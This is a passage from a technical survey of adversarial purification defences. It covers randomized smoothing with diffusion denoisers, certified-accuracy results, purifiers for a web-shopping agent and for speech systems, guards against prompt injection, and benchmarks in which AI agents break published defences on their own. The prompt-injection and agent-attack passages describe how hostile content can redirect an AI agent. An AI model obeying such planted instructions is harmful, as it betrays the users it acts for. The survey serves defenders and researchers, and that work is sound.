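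| It is safe because the system picks a purifier at random | One transferred change per image, tested on every purifier in the pool | Average share of the pool that each change fools |

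## Proving a guarantee with a denoiser and random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks can only give an upper bound. For a given image, it proves that no change shorter than a certain ℓ2 length, the certified radius, can alter the system's answer. The proof covers attacks not yet invented and attackers who have all the weights. Earlier versions of the method guaranteed smaller radii than they could have. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that the available information allows.

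### How noise leads to a guarantee

The method starts from any classifier f, known as the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of the image x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classifies them all. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c)

where ε is the noise. If the most common class has probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

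R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and an attack can only shift the centre of that cloud. The proof finds the most damage such a shift could do:

1. Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the cloud around x. The proof uses no other fact about f.
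2. The attacker adds a change δ, which moves the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖. The worst f for the defender would make its errors in the direction of the move. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that this f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For this f, the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the centre is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of class A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
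4. That probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, for pixel values from 0 to 1. At worst, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability of class A from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

The radius covers much less under the ℓ∞ budgets that most purifier tests use. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photo has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers changes of this kind only up to about 3/255. To cover 8/255 with σ = 0.5, p would have to be above 99.97%. The same radius covers even smaller changes per value in larger photos. An ImageNet photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 3 covers only about 2/255.

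### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and select the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true value.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

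If 9,000 of 10,000 copies received the selected class, the bound would be about 0.89 and the radius 0.61 instead of 0.64. Sampling also limits the maximum radius. Even if all n copies receive the selected class, the bound is only 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000. Certifying a large radius therefore requires a lot of noise.

A certificate shows that the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the system returns the correct class with a certified radius of at least r.

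### What the denoiser does

With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 levels out of 255, and ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply for classifiers trained only on clean photos. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy photos.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose strength the defender chose, whereas MagNet's reformer had to remove an attacker's pattern. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the radius, but it can't make a certificate false.

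Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. As with the guided denoiser, training for low pixel error worked less well than training the denoiser so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean one. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. It was 31% when the denoiser was trained with substitute classifiers, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service would have to do. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

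### Matching a diffusion model to the noise

A diffusion model is already trained to remove noise at many levels. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without further training of either.

The only difficulty is that the two methods scale the image differently. Smoothing produces x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, while the diffusion model expects √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α gives √α · x + √α · σz. The noise terms match when

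σ² = (1 − α)/α

and the defender runs the model at the diffusion time that has this α. This formula assumes that σ uses the diffusion model's own pixel scale, from −1 to 1. Certified radii normally use a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same noise has half the standard deviation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, therefore write the condition as (2σ)² = (1 − α)/α, with σ on the 0-to-1 scale. Carlini and colleagues instead compute the radius on the wider scale and halve it.

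For σ = 0.5 on the usual scale, α is 0.5, which corresponds to a diffusion time of about 0.26 on DiffPure's noise schedule. A defender who forgot the factor of two would get α = 0.8 and run the model as if the image had half as much noise.

DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1, corresponds to σ = 0.17. Because the theorem also allows f to be random, DiffPure with a majority vote is already a smoothed classifier and needs only the counting procedure to produce certificates. But even if all 100,000 runs agreed, the certified radius would be only about 0.65, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 3/255. The proof therefore cannot determine how robust DiffPure is at 8/255.

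### Why one denoising step can beat many

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy and used its direct estimate of the clean image. Classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step than in many, even though many steps work better for generating an image from pure noise. The single-step images were blurry but mostly faithful. Denoising in many random steps produced sharper images with invented details, some of which changed what the picture showed. Each random step adds new noise, which destroys some of the information left in the noisy copy.

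A further test suggests that the problem is randomness, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler with 18 steps, which runs the model 35 times. It raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1. The gains were smaller for a vision transformer, which is less affected by imperfect denoising.

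They also tested a denoiser trained on a single noise level, since the defence uses only one, but it did worse. At σ = 0.5, training only on that level gave 60.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for standard diffusion training, which covers a wide range of levels.

### Voting on each noisy copy

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) kept the random process but ran it many times. It denoises each noisy copy in 40 separate runs of ten steps, classifies the results and takes a vote. The winning class then counts as one answer in the usual smoothing procedure. Using more steps raised certified accuracy with this inner vote but lowered it without the vote.

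Their analysis explains why a vote can help. Starting from a noisy image xₐ, an ideal reverse process produces a clean image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − xₐ‖² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is how common x is among natural images. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are equally common, σ is 1, and the distances from the noisy image are 1 and 2. The cat picture is then about 4.5 times as likely, but a single run may still return the dog. Many runs make the majority label clear. This analysis assumes an ideal diffusion model, but the certificate doesn't, because it depends only on the counted votes.

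The inner vote takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, DensePure runs the diffusion model four million times to certify one photo. Zhang and colleagues found that, for 10,000 copies of an ImageNet photo, denoising in a single step took 553 seconds, while classifying with a ResNet-50 took 11. Their method, DiffSmooth, therefore denoises each copy once, adds a little new noise to the result 21 times and averages the classifier's scores. This raised the total time by about 40%, to 776 seconds.

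DiffSmooth needs a classifier trained on noisy images, so it loses some of the convenience of an added model. The extra noise is essential for such a classifier. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues certified 48.2% of photos with the extra noise and 29.6% when they put classifiers of this kind directly behind the denoiser. Adding the extra noise without denoising did not help on ImageNet and could severely lower accuracy.

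### Certified accuracy by radius

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes. Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned classifiers on images that were randomly noised and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead adjusted the noise with a PGD-like method until the denoised image confused the classifier, then trained on that image.

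The first table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure uses the noise level that works best at its radius, so no single system achieves all of a row's figures.

| Method | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50, trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
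| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | BEiT large | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT large, trained on noise | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The second table gives the same measure for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
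|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | Vision transformer | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-110, trained on noise and extra data | 76.2% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 43.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

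The rise on ImageNet from 49% to 71% at radius 0.5 comes more from the classifier than from the diffusion model. When Zhang and colleagues put the same single-step denoiser in front of a ResNet-50, they certified 49.0% of photos, compared with 48.6% for a ResNet-50 trained on noise. With BEiT large, a much stronger classifier that learned from extra data, they certified 71.1% with the denoiser and 70.2% with noise training. The denoiser's main benefit in these comparisons is avoiding the need to retrain the classifier.

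The 2025 results are the highest in the tables at the largest radii, but the ImageNet lead is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photos, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points, which is more than their lead over DensePure at radii 1.5 and 3.0. DensePure was ahead at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, though with a classifier more than three times as large. Hedayatnia and colleagues also claim a new record on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, but they leave out DiffSmooth, which did better with extra data. Reruns of the same method can also differ. Xiao and colleagues measured 47.0% for Carlini and colleagues' system at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, compared with 38.1% in the original paper.

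All these systems use one noise level for every input. The proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, so it doesn't cover a purifier such as SSNI, which sets the noise level separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to go beyond a single global noise level and uses a diffusion denoiser as part of its base classifier.

### Computation, abstentions and clean accuracy

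Without a denoiser, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photo using 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) points out that certifying all 50,000 validation photos at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Developers can measure certified accuracy once on test images, then have the deployed system answer each request with a smaller vote instead of certifying every input. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photo for a vote over 100 noisy copies. Single-step denoising of those copies, at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, would add about 5.5 seconds.

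The system abstains more often when fewer copies vote, because it must abstain when the vote counts of the top two classes are too close. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of photos with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified radius by pushing the probability of the correct class down to just over one half. The certificate guarantees only that g's answer won't change within that radius, so the sampled version can still abstain.

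Even when the system answers, the guarantee has a small chance of failing, usually capped at 0.1% per answer. If an attacker resubmitted an image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, a 0.1% failure rate would give a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer. The actual rate is usually far lower, and the defender can lower the cap by using more copies.

Clean accuracy falls as the noise increases. BEiT large classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet photos correctly on its own, but in Carlini and colleagues' system it scored 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. A defender who wants certificates at radius 3 has to use σ = 1 and accept 60.0% accuracy even when no one is attacking.

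Some recent work tries to avoid the thousands of runs. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the smoothed classifier's probabilities directly, then uses a one-time calibration to turn its predictions into certified radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over ordinary inputs instead of for each one. These guarantees are weaker when an attacker chooses which input to send.

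### Do certificates matter in practice?

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their tests. They argue that the guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and need thousands of runs per input. They also point out that a change can exceed the certified radius and still be imperceptible.

The largest certified ImageNet radius in the tables covers a change of only 2/255 to every pixel, half the usual ℓ∞ limit. The low-frequency attack on DiffPure has no ℓ2 limit, so its changes can fall outside the guarantee. A certificate therefore can't show that a purifier withstands every change a person would overlook.

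*LipNeXt* (2026) criticises randomized smoothing, arguing that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too much for security-critical uses. It develops networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, which gives deterministic guarantees without sampling. This requires a specially designed classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to protect an existing one.

The advantage of certified accuracy is that new attacks can't lower it. DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 25 points as attacks improved, and it could fall further. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet in 2019, and that figure still holds, apart from sampling error. Certification also doesn't require computing a gradient through the denoiser, so the faults that spoiled earlier tests of purifiers can't inflate a certified score.

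For small ℓ2 changes, certified accuracy is also fairly close to accuracy measured under attack. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% accuracy with a WideResNet fine-tuned on denoised images. At the same radius, DiffPure reached 70.0% under an exact-gradient attack, and the best comparable adversarially trained network reached 78.3% under AutoAttack. These are different systems, so the gaps don't measure exactly how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, but at this radius a defender can have a guarantee and keep most of the measured robustness.

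## Deciding whether to deploy an added model

An added model makes most sense when nobody can retrain the classifier, attackers are unlikely to study the defence, and a delay of a few seconds per prediction is acceptable. Otherwise another defence is usually better, and an added model can even make the system less robust.

### Compared with adversarial training

A defender who can retrain the classifier usually gets more protection from adversarial training than from an added model, at least against the kind of change used in training. The table compares DiffPure with adversarial training for the same types of classifier at the same budgets. The DiffPure figures are accuracy after one purification under Du and colleagues' exact-gradient PGD attack. The adversarial training figures are accuracy under AutoAttack in Nie and colleagues' comparison.

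| Test | Classifier | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 24% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 33% | 39.3% |

The scores in the two columns come from different images. Du and colleagues' 100 ImageNet photos seem easier than average, so the true gaps on ImageNet are probably wider. The adversarially trained networks date from 2022 or earlier, and later ones score higher. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of three CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench, has a top score of 71.1%, for a WideResNet-70-16 that Peng and colleagues presented in 2023. RobustBench itself may have higher scores. The best purifier score under a strong PGD attack, 62.1% for AMRM-Pure, is nine points lower, and that attack did not take the purifier's repair step into account.

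A purifier's AutoAttack score can't fairly be compared with these leaderboard scores, because AutoAttack is a weak test of purifiers that use randomness. RobustBench's maintainers acknowledge that it is often unclear which approaches improve robustness and which only make particular attacks fail. They invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations.

Adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar changes, but a purifier is not a dependable remedy, since StAdv, an attack that moves pixels, also defeats DiffPure. Lee and Kim found that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can be worse than using one of the two defences alone. Similar defences also have a poor record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues that broke nine defences that adapt at test time. A defender who already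 has a robust classifier should therefore test it against attacks with and without a purifier before deploying the two together.

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

Some AI agents act on what they see on a web page, including pictures that strangers have uploaded. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. The agent sees a simulated shop page with five products and must pick the one it was asked for. The attacker alters another product's photo to make the agent pick that product instead.

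The attacker could change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People can see such changes but still recognise the products. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

The table gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly. An unaware attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, while an aware attacker builds the attack through the defence. Lin and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy on 200 pages. A dash means they give no running time.

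| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker | Attacked pages | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 | – |
| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 | – |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 | – |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 | 1.05 |
| Divide and Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 | – |
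| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 | 0.57 |

JPEG compression lost about four fifths of its accuracy when the attacker knew about it. The better diffusion purifiers kept much more of theirs, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean images. The samples are small, though. The four-step version of Divide and Conquer scored 57.5%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 70%.

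The diffusion figures are also upper bounds, as Lin and colleagues point out. Their aware attack used exact gradients, but only 60 steps with two runs of the purifier per step. On 20 pages, they continued it to 180 steps and added a restart, which lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for Divide and Conquer. In a separate check on ten pages, they raised the budget to 128/255, half the colour range. The agent still chose correctly about a third of the time, which suggests that the attack failed to find some adversarial examples.

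An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can still prepare for likely ones. In a test at 8/255 on 126 photos containing text, the agent kept 70.6% accuracy behind JPEG at quality 20 when the attacker had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%. Web services routinely compress images, so a real attacker would have good reason to prepare for compression.

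Purifiers built for classifiers can also harm an agent when there is no attack. Many of them shrink every image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model takes as input, which makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photos, shrinking the image lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points. When Lin and colleagues kept the full resolution, purified overlapping tiles and took a vote over 20 purified copies, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. Averaging the scores of four copies lowered it by 10.8 points. At 1.41 seconds per copy, making 20 copies one after another takes about 28 seconds, so a shorter delay means lower clean accuracy.

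For this kind of agent, a fixed noise level is simpler than adapting the noise to each image, and in the study it worked at least as well. SSNI chooses a noise level for each image, but its estimate hardly rose on photos with smooth attack patterns, which look like ordinary image content. Under unaware attacks on 60 pages, a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. Removing the mask that Divide and Conquer uses to place extra noise made no measurable difference.

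Purifying only part of the page still lowers clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, the agent lost about as much accuracy as when they purified everything, because its decision depends on those photos.

### Verifying speakers

AudioPure (2023) applied DiffPure's method to short spoken commands. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure on systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

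The results below are for one verification system, tested on 4,000 pairs of recordings with a 50-step attack related to PGD. Bai and colleagues' defence, PnP-Diff-2, adds noise generated by a network trained to preserve the speaker's identity and does no denoising.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
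| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise seems to defend as well as AudioPure against an unaware attacker, and it distorts the speech by almost the same amount. When Bai and colleagues removed AudioPure's denoising stage, the error rate under the unaware attack rose only from 3.85% to 4.05%, and they concluded that most of the robustness comes from the noise.

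That conclusion holds only for unaware attackers. When the attacker knew the defence, the error rate was four times as high with plain noise as with AudioPure. Denoising may give real protection here, or it may only make the attacker's gradients less useful. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging over random runs in the aware attack, so the true error rates may be higher for all three defences.

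Delay is less of a problem for speech than for images. AudioPure took about half a second to process ten seconds of speech on an L40S processor, and PnP-Diff-2 took 0.14 seconds. However, AudioPure more than doubled the error rate on recordings that nobody had attacked.

### Detecting fake speech

A purifier can remove the evidence that a classifier needs. For example, deepfake detectors look for the faint traces that speech synthesis software leaves, and a purifier may remove those traces as noise.

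Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured this effect with a DiffPure-style purifier. They had trained its diffusion model on both real and synthetic speech to preserve the traces better. When they raised the diffusion time from 160 to 280 steps out of 1,000, the equal error rate of a detector called AASIST rose from 1.9% to 6.3% on unattacked recordings and from 20.8% to 24.4% under an ℓ∞ attack. The stronger cleaning removed useful evidence without making the detector more robust.

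Their own defence, DGAP, cleans strongly only when it suspects an attack:

1. Clean the recording lightly.
2. Compare the detector's scores before and after.
3. If the score has moved by more than a threshold, clean the original recording strongly and use the new score. Otherwise leave the recording alone.

DGAP flagged 90% to 94% of attacked recordings when the attackers didn't know about the check. Bai and colleagues used a similar signal, the change in score after AudioPure, to detect 94.8% of such attacks on speaker verification, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But when Kayhan and Yan's attackers took the check into account, they kept the change in score just below the threshold, and DGAP flagged only about a third of their recordings.

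The table gives equal error rates under aware attacks, measured on 120 real and 120 synthetic recordings. Quantization rounds the values in the sound file.

| Defence | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Quantization | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| DiffPure | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| DGAP | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Rounding beat both diffusion defences on one of the two detectors. The comparison probably favours diffusion, because it used the BPDA attack (20 steps, eight runs per step), which works better against rounding than against a diffusion purifier. DGAP also took 8 to 15 seconds on average to process an unattacked recording, while rounding takes almost no time. A defender should try simple methods like rounding before adding a diffusion model.

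### Text and other untested defences

Diffusion purifiers for text are newer. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences and finds only three diffusion defences for text classifiers. Attackers of image classifiers have spent years learning to compute gradients through purifiers. The paper lists one such technique, backpropagation in segments, among those that researchers could carry over to text.

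If a purifier has been tested only with attacks aimed at something else, its measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. That figure may be useful for judging how the system copes with attackers who don't know about the purifier. It can't show how the system would cope with an attacker who does, or even which of two defences would cope better. For example, plain noise and AudioPure had nearly identical error rates under attacks that weren't aimed at them, but their error rates differed when they were attacked directly.

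A defence may be unbroken because it is robust or because nobody has tried hard enough to break it. DiffPure looked far more robust before testers attacked it with exact gradients, and a text purifier with a high score could be much more or much less robust than that score suggests. Until someone runs a strong adaptive attack, a defender should plan as though the purifier adds no protection against an attacker who knows it is there.

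### Purifiers trained on other data

Public diffusion models learn from public images, which may look little like the images a company needs to protect. Du and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch on CIFAR-10, using purifiers trained on CIFAR-10 itself, on CINIC-10 (which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures) and on a food dataset. For each figure below, they averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purified copies of each image and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

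| Purifier's training data | Clean | BPDA attack | Exact-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 43.33% | 37.89% |
| Food | 82.75% | 36.86% | 7.65% |

The purifier trained on CINIC-10 did as well as the one trained on CIFAR-10, but CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10 images, so this did not test the purifier on unfamiliar data. The result suggests that adding more varied images to the training set does no harm. The purifier trained on food images gave almost no protection.

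Measuring clean accuracy or running a BPDA attack might not reveal the problem. Clean accuracy was only eight points lower with the food purifier than with the CIFAR-10 one, a loss a defender might accept. The BPDA attack left accuracy at 36.86%, nearly five times the accuracy under an exact-gradient attack. A company that wants to protect medical scans or satellite pictures with a public diffusion model should therefore run an exact-gradient attack on its own images first.

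### Detectors that guard language models

Developers of language models already deploy detectors on a large scale. These detectors, called guards, are classifiers that screen users' messages, the model's answers or the text an agent reads, and block anything that looks like an attack. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document.

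VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives figures from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. In Anthropic's own tests with agents that use tools, 4% of prompt injections succeeded, and additional safeguards cut that to 0.6%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at the lower rate would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

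A defender needs to know both the share of attacks that the guard blocks and the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly refuses, because a guard that refused everything would block every attack. Since attacks are rare, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can mean that most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Fixed tests can be misleading for defences against prompt injection, as they are for images. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten of these defences on five models, using an attacker that adapts to each defence. Fixed benchmarks often overestimated how well the defences worked, and many defences either made the agent much less useful or were insecure.

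### AI agents as attackers

Building an adaptive attack used to take an expert, which gave some protection to systems that weren't worth an expert's time. AI agents are reducing the need for an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language-model agents could break published image defences on their own. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences tested in their original research code and 87% of a second set, which experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, respectively.

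In an earlier version of the benchmark, the real-world set had 51 implementations from 46 papers. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeded if accuracy fell below half its level on the unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively break a defence, because their copies of the defences may have used poor settings.

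The agents' failure to break a defence is little reason to trust that defence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real-world code in that version, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form. It could compute gradients through 22 of them and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

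Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for 2026 models, so the 37% is best read as a lower limit on what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents, mostly by recombining known ideas, devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Defenders can no longer assume that a system is too obscure for anyone to attack properly, but they can use such agents to test a defence before deploying it.

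### Choosing a defence

In the table, a low-cost error is one like mislabelling a holiday photo, and a high-cost error is one like sending a payment to the wrong person. The attacker's knowledge matters most, and a defender who is unsure how much the attacker knows should choose a row that assumes the attacker knows more.

| Attacker | Delay allowed | Cost of an error | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
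| Reuses attacks made for other systems | Milliseconds | Low | JPEG compression, rounding or another simple transformation |
| Reuses attacks made for other systems | Seconds | Moderate | A diffusion purifier with a fixed noise level, run at full resolution and trained on similar data |
| Attacks rarely and doesn't know about the detector | Milliseconds for most inputs | Moderate | A detector that sends flagged inputs to a slower check |
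| Knows the classifier but not the purifier | Seconds | Moderate | A purifier only if it withstands attacks built through public purifiers; otherwise adversarial training |
| Knows the whole defence but makes only small pixel changes | Milliseconds | Moderate or high | An adversarially trained classifier, without a purifier unless tests show that it helps |
| Knows the whole defence, and nobody can retrain the classifier | Seconds | Moderate | A purifier tested with exact gradients, plus limits on what the system may do without approval |
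| Makes small ℓ2 changes, and the defender needs a guarantee | Seconds to minutes | High | Randomized smoothing with a denoiser, with a person handling abstentions |
| Knows the whole defence and can keep trying, or can make any change that people overlook | Any | High | No reliance on a purifier or detector alone; a limit on attempts and an independent check before any costly action |
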